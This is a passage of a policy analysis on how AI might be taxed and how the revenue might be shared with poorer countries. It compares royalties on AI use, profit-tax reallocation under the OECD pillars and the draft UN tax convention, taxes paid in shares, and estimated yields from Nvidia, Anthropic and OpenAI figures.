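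### Free, bundled and self-hosted models

A ten percent royalty on subscription fees would collect nothing from a free service, so a developer could avoid it by dropping its fee and selling advertisements. A fixed charge per token would cover free use, but the developer might then withdraw the free service from countries where advertisers pay little, which are mostly poor. It seems better to include advertising revenue in the royalty base than to charge developers for free use.

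Royalties are harder to calculate for bundled products. Suppose a company used to sell office software for $20 a month and now sells it only with an AI assistant, for $30. A 10 percent royalty could be $3 on the full price, $1 on the increase, or 20 cents if the company declares that the assistant accounts for only $2 of the price. Faivre and Cen consider it hard to choose which firm and which activity to tax, because "AI-ness" is difficult to define. An auditor could set a minimum value for the assistant by multiplying the number of tokens it uses by the price the company charges outside developers for the same model.

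The exemption for businesses creates a related gap. A language-learning app charges $5 a month and spends $1 of it on tokens from an American developer. The developer's sale to the app is exempt because the app is a business, and the learner buys lessons rather than tokens, so neither sale incurs the royalty. Closing the gap would require charging the app for the AI part of its sales in every country where it has learners.

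A country that only wants revenue for itself can avoid this problem by using value-added tax (VAT), a general consumption tax that covers the whole $5 without anyone having to define AI. Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that governments already have adequate tools for taxing AI, and for national budgets he may well be right. But VAT revenue stays in the country that collects it, so an AI royalty paid into a shared pool would still need to separate AI from everything else.

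Companies that run open models on their own machines would escape a royalty, just as they can escape a charge on computation, because no one bills them for using the model. The exemption for businesses reduces this problem, since a bank that uses AI internally would owe nothing even if it bought tokens from a developer. The royalty is lost mainly when a company uses its own copy to serve consumers. If the royalty also covered business use, a bank with a $50 million token bill could save $5 million a year by running an open model itself, and many large companies would consider it.

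Casar's answer is to charge the company that runs the model, but officials would then have to decide whether the company runs it to save on staff costs. A cloud company that sells access to an open model is easier to charge because it bills its customers like any other seller.

### Taxing consumption first and capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the main economic case for taxing final use in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They point out that governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. If AI replaces workers, a growing share of national income goes to the owners of capital, and wage taxes raise a shrinking share of what governments need.

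They calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. Let α be capital's share of output, so that workers receive 1 − α. Let ε measure how strongly people reduce their work when tax cuts their take-home pay. A higher rate takes more of each wage but also shrinks the amount of work and therefore output. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

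(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Capital's share is now about a third. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Capital's share of output | Wage tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

All American taxes together come to about 25 percent of output. Once capital receives 80 percent of income, even a 91 percent tax on wages could not raise that much. But the formula describes shares, and 5 percent of an economy ten times as large would equal half of today's output. Korinek and Lockwood accept that wages could rise in absolute terms while labour's share falls.

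Their replacement is a tax on consumption. If the rate stays constant, people pay the same percentage whether they spend now or later, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. It also taxes the wealth people already have, so a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent levy on existing wealth. A tax on chips or robots discourages investment, so in this first stage they would use it only if consumption taxes fell short. A token tax on final users is acceptable because it works as a consumption tax.

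The second stage begins if AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce. People's purchases are then too small a part of the economy to provide enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best annual harvest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is around 4 percent. With fast growth and a different but common assumption about preferences, it is about 11 percent.

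This argument concerns one government that pays equal transfers to its own residents. If each country follows the advice separately, Kenya's consumption tax moves money between Kenyans. The developer's shareholders do most of their spending outside Kenya, where its tax does not apply. The theory gives good reasons to tax use, but no reason to send the revenue to another country.

Revenue from a royalty on use may also shrink over time. Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run, because a few owners receive most of the income from AI software. But in the long run, almost all income in their model goes to the owners of hardware, so revenue from a software tax shrinks as a share of the economy. If token prices fell by 90 percent while use rose fivefold, a percentage royalty would raise half as much as before. An agreement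 meant to last for decades would therefore need a way to move from charging for use to charging for hardware or capital.

### One percent of a developer's sales

Suppose a developer sells $100 billion of AI services in a year, including $1 billion in one country. A 10 percent charge on sales in that country would give it $100 million. If the developer spent $110 billion and made a loss, the country would still receive $100 million, while a tax on profit would raise nothing. Casar similarly says his own proposal would work even if employers fired workers before AI companies showed a profit, according to Common Dreams.

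This reliability can be hard on the developer. If its profit were 5 percent of sales, it would earn $50 million in that country and owe $100 million in royalties. It would then have to raise its prices, accept a loss or stop selling there.

Exempting business inputs could also remove most of the revenue. If businesses made 80 percent of the purchases, the charge would raise $20 million instead of $100 million. A 2 percent charge on all use would raise the same $20 million. Korinek and Lockwood note that the economic cost of a tax tends to rise with the square of its rate, and by that rule of thumb the lower charge would have about a fifth of the economic cost. But it would also tax production, which they advise against on theoretical grounds, and it would accumulate along supply chains. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a small royalty, since no one would have to separate business customers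 from private ones.

### Who bears the charge

The country gains less than the full $100 million if the developer raises its prices there. How much it raises them depends on its costs and its competitors.

In a simple example, a developer with no serious competitors spends $10 a month to serve each subscription, and demand falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $30. Its most profitable price is $20. A 10 percent royalty on its receipts raises that price to about $20.56. The developer then pays $2.06 in royalties on each subscription and recovers only 56 cents of it from the customer.

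If serving customers cost nothing, the developer would not raise its price, because the price that earned the most before the tax would still earn the most when the developer kept 90 percent of the revenue. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* argues similarly that the owners of large internet companies may bear a tax on revenue because each extra sale costs the companies so little. But if strong competition had already pushed the price down to the $10 cost, the price would have to rise to $11.11, and customers would bear the whole tax.

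The best evidence so far comes from digital services taxes, which some countries levy on large internet companies' revenue from local customers. In *Navigating the Amazon*, Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) found that Amazon raised its fees to sellers by about half the amount of the tax, and that the sellers passed most of the increase on to consumers. They conclude that large digital firms bear only a small part of the burden. The fee increase alone doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it implies that Amazon still bore about half the tax unless it recovered the rest elsewhere.

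Companies have responded differently to taxes on digital services. Google added a 5 percent charge for Austrian customers, while eBay declined to pass on the British tax, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. Netflix raised its Australian prices by more than 10 percent after Australia extended its 10 percent consumption tax to digital downloads, according to the Tax Foundation.

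AI probably falls somewhere between these cases. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so AI companies have more reason than an advertising platform to raise prices, and competition between developers would add to that pressure. If local users bear half of the $100 million, only $50 million comes from the developer. If they bear all of it, the country has taxed its own people and gained nothing from the frontier state, though its government may still spend the money well.

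Higher prices also drive some users away. Irwin and colleagues warn that a token tax could exclude people who can only just afford AI. If a tax raises the price of a subscription from $20 to $22, a user who values it at $21 will cancel. She loses the service, the developer loses a customer, and the government collects no tax from her.

### Where the users are and where the need is

Poor countries buy less AI, so a tax on use gives them less money. A rich country of 10 million people might buy $1 billion worth of the developer's services, while a poor country of 100 million buys $50 million worth. If each levies its own 10 percent tax, the rich country collects $10 per person and the poor one 5 cents. Raising the poor country's rate to 50 percent would still bring in only 25 cents per person, and fewer people would use AI.

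Suppose instead that the developer pays 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or $10 billion, into a pool. For simplicity, assume the pool is divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, at $1.25 each. The figures in the table are net of what local users pay in higher prices and don't account for any fall in use.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from its own tax | $100 million | $5 million |
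| Net gain if users bear half | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Net gain if users bear all | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payment from the pool | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| Net result if users bear half | Loss of $37.5 million | Gain of $122.5 million |
| Net result if users bear all | Loss of $87.5 million | Gain of $120 million |

The pool pays the poor country 25 times as much as its own tax would raise. Who bears the charge also matters much less there, because almost all the money comes from users and shareholders elsewhere. The pool could exempt users in the poor country, which would protect those who can barely afford AI and cost only $5 million of the pool's $10 billion. It would then have to watch for customers in rich countries who opened accounts in poor ones.

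The rich country, which develops no frontier AI, does badly under the pool and would do better with its own tax, so it has good reason to refuse to join.

As a compromise, each country could keep half of the charge on its users and pay the other half into the pool. Before price effects, the rich country would receive about $56 million. The poor country would receive $65 million, with $2.5 million from its own users and $62.5 million from the pool. If users bore half of the charge, the rich country would have a net gain of about $6 million.

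The result for the frontier state depends on whether the royalty covers sales within its own borders. Suppose Americans buy 40 percent of the developer's services and own all its shares. If the royalty covers those sales and users everywhere bear all of it, Americans pay $4 billion through higher prices. If users bear half, Americans pay $7 billion, with $2 billion coming from users and $5 billion from shareholders.

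If the United States exempts its domestic sales, the pool shrinks to $6 billion. Americans then pay $3 billion if foreign users bear half of the royalty. If foreign users bear all of it, Japanese and German customers would finance the payments to poor countries, while Americans would pay nothing even though their country hosts the developer. Other countries' token taxes have the same weakness because they cannot cover what Americans buy at home.

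## Taxing AI profits and dividing the right to tax them

A tax on profit gives a developer less reason to raise its prices than a royalty does, because the price that earns the most profit before the tax still earns the most after it. But unlike a royalty, it raises nothing from a developer that loses money, and most countries whose people buy AI services can tax little of the profit those services earn.

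### Why customers' countries tax so little of the profit

The League of Nations produced the first model tax treaties in 1928 to prevent double taxation and encourage trade, as Bajpai explains in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (2026). Thousands of treaties between pairs of countries now follow that pattern. They generally let a country tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there, meaning an office or other fixed place of business. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has some 65 million users in Bangladesh and no local office. A developer in California can likewise sell AI subscriptions in Dhaka without an office there.

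A country can set its own rule for taxing foreign companies if it has no tax treaty with their home country. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, and since December 2024 it has charged foreign companies an effective 3 percent of their gross digital revenue in Kenya. According to Human Rights Watch, this levy and the smaller tax it replaced brought in a combined $12 million in one fiscal year. Kenya has the legal right to tax these companies but struggles to enforce the tax.

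Even where a developer opens an office, it can report most of the profit elsewhere. Suppose its German subsidiary sells $1 billion of AI services a year, and a sister company in a country with a 5 percent tax rate owns the rights to the model. The subsidiary pays the sister company $900 million for those rights, spends $80 million on staff and marketing, and reports a profit of $20 million. At a 30 percent rate, Germany collects $6 million. If the fee were $700 million, Germany would collect $66 million.

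Tax law requires the fee to match what unrelated companies would agree on. But developers rarely sell the same rights to outsiders, so German inspectors have little to compare the fee with. The developer can also shift profit out of its home country by selling the foreign rights to the sister company while they are still cheap.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that such methods cost governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year, and that companies shift about 40 percent of global corporate profits offshore. The second claim overstates the study it cites, which estimated the share shifted only for profits that multinationals make outside their home countries, a much smaller total. Tax avoidance has become harder since Apple paid almost nothing on billions in profit. Apple and Google now each pay about 15.6 percent worldwide, compared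 with an average statutory rate of 20.2 percent in OECD countries.

Most of the tax the technology companies pay goes to the United States. Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax there but earns less than half of its revenue there, according to the Windfall Trust. Americans can reply that Google's engineers and research are also largely in the United States, and that a customer's country contributes less to the profit than its share of sales suggests. The main question in dividing the right to tax is how much less it contributes.

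### Pillar One

The OECD proposed a two-part plan that more than 140 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. The first part, Pillar One, would let *market countries*, where a company's customers are, tax part of its profit even if it has no office there. It would cover groups with sales above €20 billion and profits above 10 percent of sales. The sales threshold could fall to €10 billion after seven years, according to Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*.

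Pillar One treats a company's profit up to 10 percent of sales as a normal return and doesn't change which countries may tax it. Market countries may tax 25 percent of the profit above that level, called residual profit, which is divided between them in proportion to the company's sales in each.

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion. Its normal return is $10 billion, so its residual profit is $20 billion. Pillar One reallocates $5 billion of that. A country with 1 percent of the sales may tax $50 million of the $5 billion. At a 20 percent rate, it collects $10 million.

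That country's people spent $1 billion on the developer's services, so the tax is equivalent to a royalty of 1 percent. The yield depends heavily on the developer's margin:

| Profit as a share of sales | Tax collected on $1 billion of local sales |
|---|---|
| Loss, or up to 10% | Nothing |
| 15% | $2.5 million |
| 30% | $10 million |
| 50% | $20 million |

If a developer can deduct past losses from later profits, as companies usually can, payments will start some years after it becomes profitable. Even then, poor countries would gain little. A country of 100 million people that buys $50 million of the developer's services would collect $500,000, or half a cent per person.

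Pillar One has a practical advantage over a royalty because it doesn't require a definition of AI. It covers very large and profitable companies in most industries, so an auditor doesn't have to decide how much of an office-software subscription pays for the AI assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* criticizes this breadth, arguing that a plan to tax the digital economy suffered "mission creep" once it covered companies that were not especially digital.

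Pillar One is also closer than a royalty to a payment from one state to another, because the country that now taxes the reallocated profit has to give up its right to do so to prevent double taxation. Suppose the United States taxes all of the developer's profit and Americans buy 40 percent of its services. Of the $5 billion in reallocated profit, the United States can still tax $2 billion as a market country, and other countries gain the right to tax the remaining $3 billion. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the US Treasury loses $630 million, while the developer pays about the same total tax as before.

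According to the Tax Foundation, the Joint Committee on Taxation, which makes estimates for Congress, expected the United States to lose only $1.4 billion in tax revenue in a single year. The committee also projected that American groups would generate about 70 percent of the reallocated profit. The United States would probably have recovered much of its loss by taxing other companies that sell there, and some of the reallocated profit would have come from low-tax countries.

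The United States nonetheless withdrew its support for the whole plan by executive order in January 2025, and in February 2026 Treasury officials said that "Pillar One is 'dead'", as Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported. The countries in the OECD's negotiating forum have since agreed to hold a new dialogue on digital taxation rather than revive the Pillar One treaty, according to Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives*.

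That dialogue has not got far. In June 2026 Rebecca Burch, a senior US Treasury official, said that the forum must look at the evidence before deciding whether existing rules are inadequate, and she disputed that broader taxing rights are the answer (EY, 2026). The G7 expected a progress report from the OECD by the end of the year, according to RegFollower.

### Pillar Two and the American exemption

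Pillar Two, which is in force in many countries, sets a minimum tax of 15 percent, country by country, on groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a developer books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, the shortfall is 10 percentage points, so some government may collect a top-up of $1 billion, ignoring deductions.

The low-tax country has the first claim if it has enacted a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise, the parent company's country can collect the tax under the *income inclusion rule*. If neither country does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*.

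American groups have been exempt from the last two rules since 1 January 2026. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* reports that Congress drafted measures to retaliate against countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule, and that the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exclude American groups. The forum's 147 members accepted the arrangement in January 2026, as the OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). The official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

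American developers still have to pay domestic top-up taxes, as EY (2026) noted. If the low-tax country in the example has such a tax, it collects the $1 billion from an American developer as it would from a Chinese one. Otherwise, no other country can use Pillar Two to collect it from the American developer. When the deal took effect, the United States was the only country with this exemption, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), so Chinese groups remained subject to all three rules wherever countries had enacted them.

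The minimum tax remains in place despite the exemption, but it does little to share AI revenue. The low-tax country that attracted the profit has the first claim to the tax, followed by the country where the company has its headquarters. A country where the company has customers but no office gets nothing. A country where it has an office may gain indirectly, because shifting profit elsewhere saves the company less tax. In the German example, moving a dollar of profit saves 15 cents of tax instead of 25.

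### A progressive global tax

The Windfall Trust proposes to build on both pillars. Market countries' share of residual profit would rise gradually from 25 percent to 30, 40 or even 50 percent, and the minimum tax rate from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. Each country would still set its own rates for companies below the international thresholds. The tax would be progressive because the largest and most profitable multinationals would pay more than ordinary companies.

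At a 50 percent share, the country with 1 percent of the developer's sales would collect $20 million instead of $10 million. The higher minimum rate would affect the developer more. If it now pays 15.6 percent on its $30 billion of profit, or $4.7 billion, a 25 percent rate would raise its tax to $7.5 billion.

A company could respond by splitting itself into smaller legal entities, as the essay acknowledges. Counting the whole group's sales and profits, as both pillars do, would stop the simplest version of this, but a developer could still split into several companies with different owners.

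The essay gives a "ballpark" estimate that the higher minimum rate would raise at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue. It starts from an OECD estimate that the 15 percent minimum would raise between $155 billion and $190 billion, and reasons that a 25 percent minimum would raise several times as much because most countries' effective rates lie between 15 and 25 percent. Work by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, gives some support for a large increase. It estimated that the European Union could roughly double its revenue from the minimum tax by raising the rate from 15 to 21 percent.

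The $400 billion figure is still closer to a guess than an estimate. The essay gives no calculation for it. It mentions the exemption for American companies but does not subtract the tax they would not pay. It also does not account for governments that would return the extra tax to companies as subsidies. The figure covers every industry, and the essay gives no separate figure for AI.

Where the money would go is a bigger problem for a sharing scheme. The essay compares its $400 billion with the roughly $500 billion that developing countries need each year to deal with climate change. But revenue from the minimum tax would go first to low-tax countries and headquarters countries, so developing countries might receive only a small part of it. The larger reallocated share would reach more countries, but it would still be divided based on sales. The essay presents the plan as a long-term strategy,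 arguing that political conditions could change within four years and that a severe recession or economic crisis caused by AI could also win support for more radical proposals.

### The UN tax convention

Developing countries have tried to move the negotiation from the OECD to the United Nations, where they have a majority. UN members are drafting three binding agreements: a framework convention on tax cooperation, a protocol on cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes. Negotiators are due to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). The United States left the talks in February 2025 and has said it will oppose the result.

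Article 5 of the framework convention covers the right to tax. The January 2026 draft said that all countries where companies create value, find markets or generate revenue "have a right to tax a portion" of the income (UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026)). The July draft says only that a fair allocation "shall reflect the real economic contribution" of each country, including countries with markets, users or data, with or without a physical presence.

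The July text also dropped an explicit duty in Article 5 to renegotiate tax treaties that conflict with it. The African Group, which speaks for 54 states, concluded that the article no longer contained a commitment, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). Under Article 21, countries still have a weaker duty to bring their treaties into line gradually and to negotiate in good faith when a partner asks.

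The services protocol has more practical rules. It would let a customer's country tax fees for services, insurance premiums and *automated digital services*, which a company provides over a network with minimal human involvement. The country could tax the gross payment up to a maximum rate, or the company could choose to pay the country's ordinary rate on its net profit instead.

The draft leaves every maximum rate blank. Its rule for calculating net profit is also vague, calling for a "reasonable allocation" that takes into account the country's share of the company's gross revenue. Article 12B of the UN's model treaty has a more precise formula, which multiplies local revenue by the company's profit margin and lets the country tax 30 percent of the result. No treaty containing Article 12B was in force when *Options for a UN Protocol on Services* (Picciotto, 2026) compared the methods.

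The table applies four methods to the developer with $100 billion of sales, including $1 billion in the taxing country. The assumed rates are 3 percent for the gross tax and 20 percent for the profit tax.

| Method | Margin of 30% | Margin of 5% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross tax on local sales | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Pillar One | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Article 12B formula | $18 million | $3 million | Nothing |
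| All profit divided by sales | $60 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The company can choose between gross and net taxation, and will usually pick whichever costs less. If "reasonable allocation" means the Article 12B formula, the developer with a 30 percent margin chooses net taxation and pays $18 million. If it means dividing all profit among countries in proportion to sales, the developer chooses the gross tax and pays $30 million. A developer making a loss would choose net taxation and probably pay nothing, so the country would lose the main advantage of a charge on sales.

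*The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, an analysis by the tax research centre ICTD, finds other ways to exploit the net option. A company could place a few employees in a country and argue that only the income they generate is taxable there. The draft also uses the profit of the company providing the service, whereas Article 12B refers to the whole group's profit. Under the draft, a developer could therefore sell through a subsidiary that earns very little, much like the German one.

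### Whether the protocol would reach AI developers

The July draft names cloud computing and search engines but not AI services. In August the African Group asked negotiators to add AI services and to change "minimal" human involvement to "no or minimal". Russia supported naming AI. According to RegFollower, participants at a separate meeting of the UN's tax committee also suggested updating the definition, because AI services involve varying amounts of human work.

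AI developers probably wouldn't escape tax just because the draft protocol doesn't name AI. The draft has a general category that covers "any payment in consideration for any service", as the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, complains in *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026). Naming AI would mainly settle which rules decide where the income arises. A free chatbot would escape both a gross tax on users' payments and a royalty on subscriptions, unless the country taxed the advertising revenue or a share of the company's overall profit.

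The larger gap is the absence of the United States. According to EY, the protocol would apply to residents of the states that join it. It would therefore not cover a developer resident only in the United States, and countries would have to tax that developer under their own laws and existing treaties. If Ireland joined, the protocol would cover the developer's sales through an Irish subsidiary, and it could also cover Chinese developers if China joined.

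ICTD finds that existing treaties cover more than 80 percent of the world's cross-border trade in services, so a protocol that left them unchanged would have a limited effect. Negotiators have not yet decided whether the protocol would override them.

Low-income countries already have considerable freedom to tax foreign companies, because treaties cover only 11 percent of their services imports. A protocol with low maximum rates might reduce that freedom. In return, a company's home country would have to credit the tax against its own, which makes the company less likely to pass the cost on to customers. But the United States would not have to give this credit while it stayed outside the protocol. The National Foreign Trade Council says American law does not allow a credit for taxes that are not income taxes, such as digital services taxes.

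### Supporters, opponents and the Nairobi session

The African Group defends gross taxation because it is simple. Many poor countries cannot realistically audit a multinational's worldwide costs, but they can tax a payment. Russia and Zambia broadly support the draft's reliance on gross payments, while India also wants a workable net option. Sceptics, including Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, argue that a tax that ignores costs can exceed the whole profit.

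National Foreign Trade Council members have a point when margins are thin, and the same problem arises with a royalty. The net option is supposed to solve it, but the members cannot tell whether it would work until negotiators define "reasonable allocation".

The association also cites a study of a similar article in the UN model treaty by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The study found that lost trade, investment and growth would cancel out all the revenue that developing countries gained. The result warrants some caution, partly because an international business organisation commissioned the study. The article also covers services in general, and software sold from abroad usually brings less local investment than an engineering project does.

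The other main dispute is whether the protocol's rules should be optional. European countries want each state to choose which of its treaties the protocol changes. China also favours flexibility, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). Ghana objected that little of the protocol would remain if its core rules were optional. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, would allow reservations on rates and timelines but not on the core articles, according to its *SC Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services* (2026).

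If consensus fails, a simple majority can decide the text of a protocol. Some European delegates were angry enough about the July draft to sit out part of an afternoon at the August session. Their countries would not have to join a protocol if they were outvoted, and a protocol without the home countries of large companies would have few profits to divide. The African Group was also unhappy, because the draft had not adopted the group's proposed text. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the August session a procedural gain for African states but not a breakthrough on substance.

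The next session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 10 December. Delegates had a revised framework convention, published on 16 November, that left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. As of 7 December, the talks had produced no final outcome.

The first week showed the same divisions. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of live updates on the talks, reported that India won broad support for defining harmful tax practices as those that distort cross-border taxation or erode another country's tax base. But the draft did not oblige countries to end such practices or avoid new ones. Delegates also disagreed over whether the convention needs its own article on exchanging tax information. Such exchange matters for any tax on AI profit because a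 country that sees only local sales cannot check a developer's worldwide profit margin. At the end of the week, Ireland, speaking for the European Union, again asked for optional protocols and a convention that complements existing rules. Three more sessions are due in 2027.

### Taxes paid in shares

A government can also collect tax in shares instead of cash. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-time US tax of this kind on companies developing generative AI. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has 95 million shares. If it issues 5 million more to the government, the government owns 5 percent of the company, worth $50 billion. The developer spends no cash, but its existing owners bear the cost because their stake falls to 95 percent.

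A tax collected in shares applies even to a developer that makes losses, and the shares gain value if the developer later succeeds. It also avoids much of the dispute over where profit arises, because a share in the parent company is a claim on the whole group. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits arguing that the tax takes private property and that the government must therefore pay for the shares. They also expect challenges under a constitutional rule that limits direct federal taxes.

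Their proposal would give the shares to the American public. One of their arguments is that the public should own part of AI because developers built it from a shared stock of human writing, images and conversation. Much of that material came from people outside the United States, who on this reasoning have a claim too.

Foreign states would find it hard to enforce that claim themselves. Kenya could demand shares in a local subsidiary, but those would be worth little if the subsidiary earned as little as the German one. Kenya has no practical way to make an American parent issue shares. The United States would have to collect the parent's shares and assign some to an international pool, either directly or through a trust.

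Congress would probably object to foreign governments voting on how a leading AI company behaves. Non-voting shares would reduce that objection, though Bearer-Friend and Polcz value public ownership partly for the influence it brings. The pool would also need income. If the developer with $30 billion of profit paid a third of it in dividends, a 5 percent stake would bring in $500 million a year. If it reinvested everything, the pool would receive nothing unless it sold shares. Even so, once the pool legally owned the shares, taking them back would be harder for a later Congress than cancelling next year's payment.

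## How much money each charge would raise

Based on late-2026 figures, a 5 percent charge on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $22 billion a year. The same charge on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $5 billion. A tax on those two developers' profits would raise nothing, because neither makes a profit.

### Yields at the current pace

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, or $430 billion a year at that rate. The whole company's operating profit that quarter was $77.5 billion, according to Nvidia, or $310 billion a year at the same rate.

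*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts five companies' planned data-centre spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion in total. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

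The table applies rates of 1 and 5 percent to sales and spending, and 5 and 25 percent to profit. The last column divides the yield at the higher rate among 700 million people, roughly the population of the countries the World Bank classifies as low-income.

| Base | Yearly amount | Low rate | High rate | Per person at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $107.6 billion × 4 = $430 billion | 1%: $4.3 billion | 5%: $21.5 billion | $31 |
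| Capital spending by five firms | $828 billion | 1%: $8.3 billion | 5%: $41.4 billion | $59 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | ($17 billion + $10 billion) × 4 = $108 billion | 1%: $1.1 billion | 5%: $5.4 billion | $8 |
| Operating profit of Anthropic and OpenAI | None | 5%: nothing | 25%: nothing | Nothing |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $77.5 billion × 4 = $310 billion | 5%: $15.5 billion | 25%: $77.5 billion | $111 |

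These yields assume that every company pays and none changes its behaviour. They also leave out much of the industry. Including AMD, Google's own chips and Chinese chipmakers would raise the first row, and including Google's and China's AI services would raise the third. The spending row is probably too high for AI alone, because it includes Amazon's spending on warehouses and SpaceX's spending on rockets.

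Multiplying a quarter by four is also misleading for a company that is growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre sales grew by about a fifth from the previous quarter, when they were $89.0 billion, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If its fourth quarter only matches its third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, not the $68 billion implied by the table. OpenAI, on the other hand, told investors that it ended September at a pace of about $50 billion a year, $10 billion more than four times its quarterly revenue.

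The two developers also count sales differently. Anthropic includes what customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the developer receives $70, a 5 percent royalty on reported revenue would be $5 if the developer reports the full price and $3.50 if it reports only its share. A royalty would therefore need its own definition of revenue, preferably the price the customer pays.

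### Why a tax on developers' profit raises so little

Anthropic's last two quarters show how quickly a profit tax can stop raising money. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third, revenue rose by nearly half, but operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and the company lost $567 million.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
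|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |
| 25% tax on operating profit | $244 million | Nothing |
| 5% royalty on revenue | $580 million | $850 million |

According to Nolan, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive computing power that it had rented at short notice, but also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, which had little to do with selling AI, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, and a 25 percent tax would have raised about $360 million. The payment to poor countries would therefore have depended on how the tax treated those charges.

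The definition of profit matters even more for the net result. Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for its financing agreements. If a tax allowed Anthropic to deduct that sum from future profits, the company would pay no tax for about 24 years at its second-quarter rate of profit. The drafters of a sensible tax would anticipate this deduction and disallow it.

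OpenAI is much further from paying a profit tax. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to Dina. A 5 percent royalty would still raise $500 million from it each quarter. But with losses that large, OpenAI would have to pay the royalty with investors' money unless it could raise its prices. States would then be sharing investors' capital, and the payments would stop if investors stopped funding the company.

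Developers may also be keeping prices low to grow quickly, as Growiec and colleagues suggest. If so, profits could rise sharply once growth slows, and a profit tax that raises nothing in 2026 could raise a great deal later. A scheme could charge a small royalty from the start and add a profit tax that raises money only if those profits arrive.

### Chipmakers, cloud companies and double counting

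Most of the profits of the AI boom so far have come from chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, or $261 billion at an annual rate. An extra charge of 25 percent of operating profit would take about 30 percent of that net income. Nvidia, unlike any AI developer, could pay that much and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world.

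Cloud companies are in between. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, and 25 percent of that would be about $33 billion. But much of its profit comes from products such as office software and Windows. The table leaves this charge out because it would be a tax on a large technology company more than on AI.

A company can also be profitable and short of cash. All of the five big spenders except Microsoft spent more on investment than their operations brought in during the third quarter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Such a company can still report a profit because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over several years. But if the tax code lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year, a building boom can wipe out its taxable profit. A charge on capital spending, by contrast, collects the most during a boom, when the companies have the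 least cash to spare.

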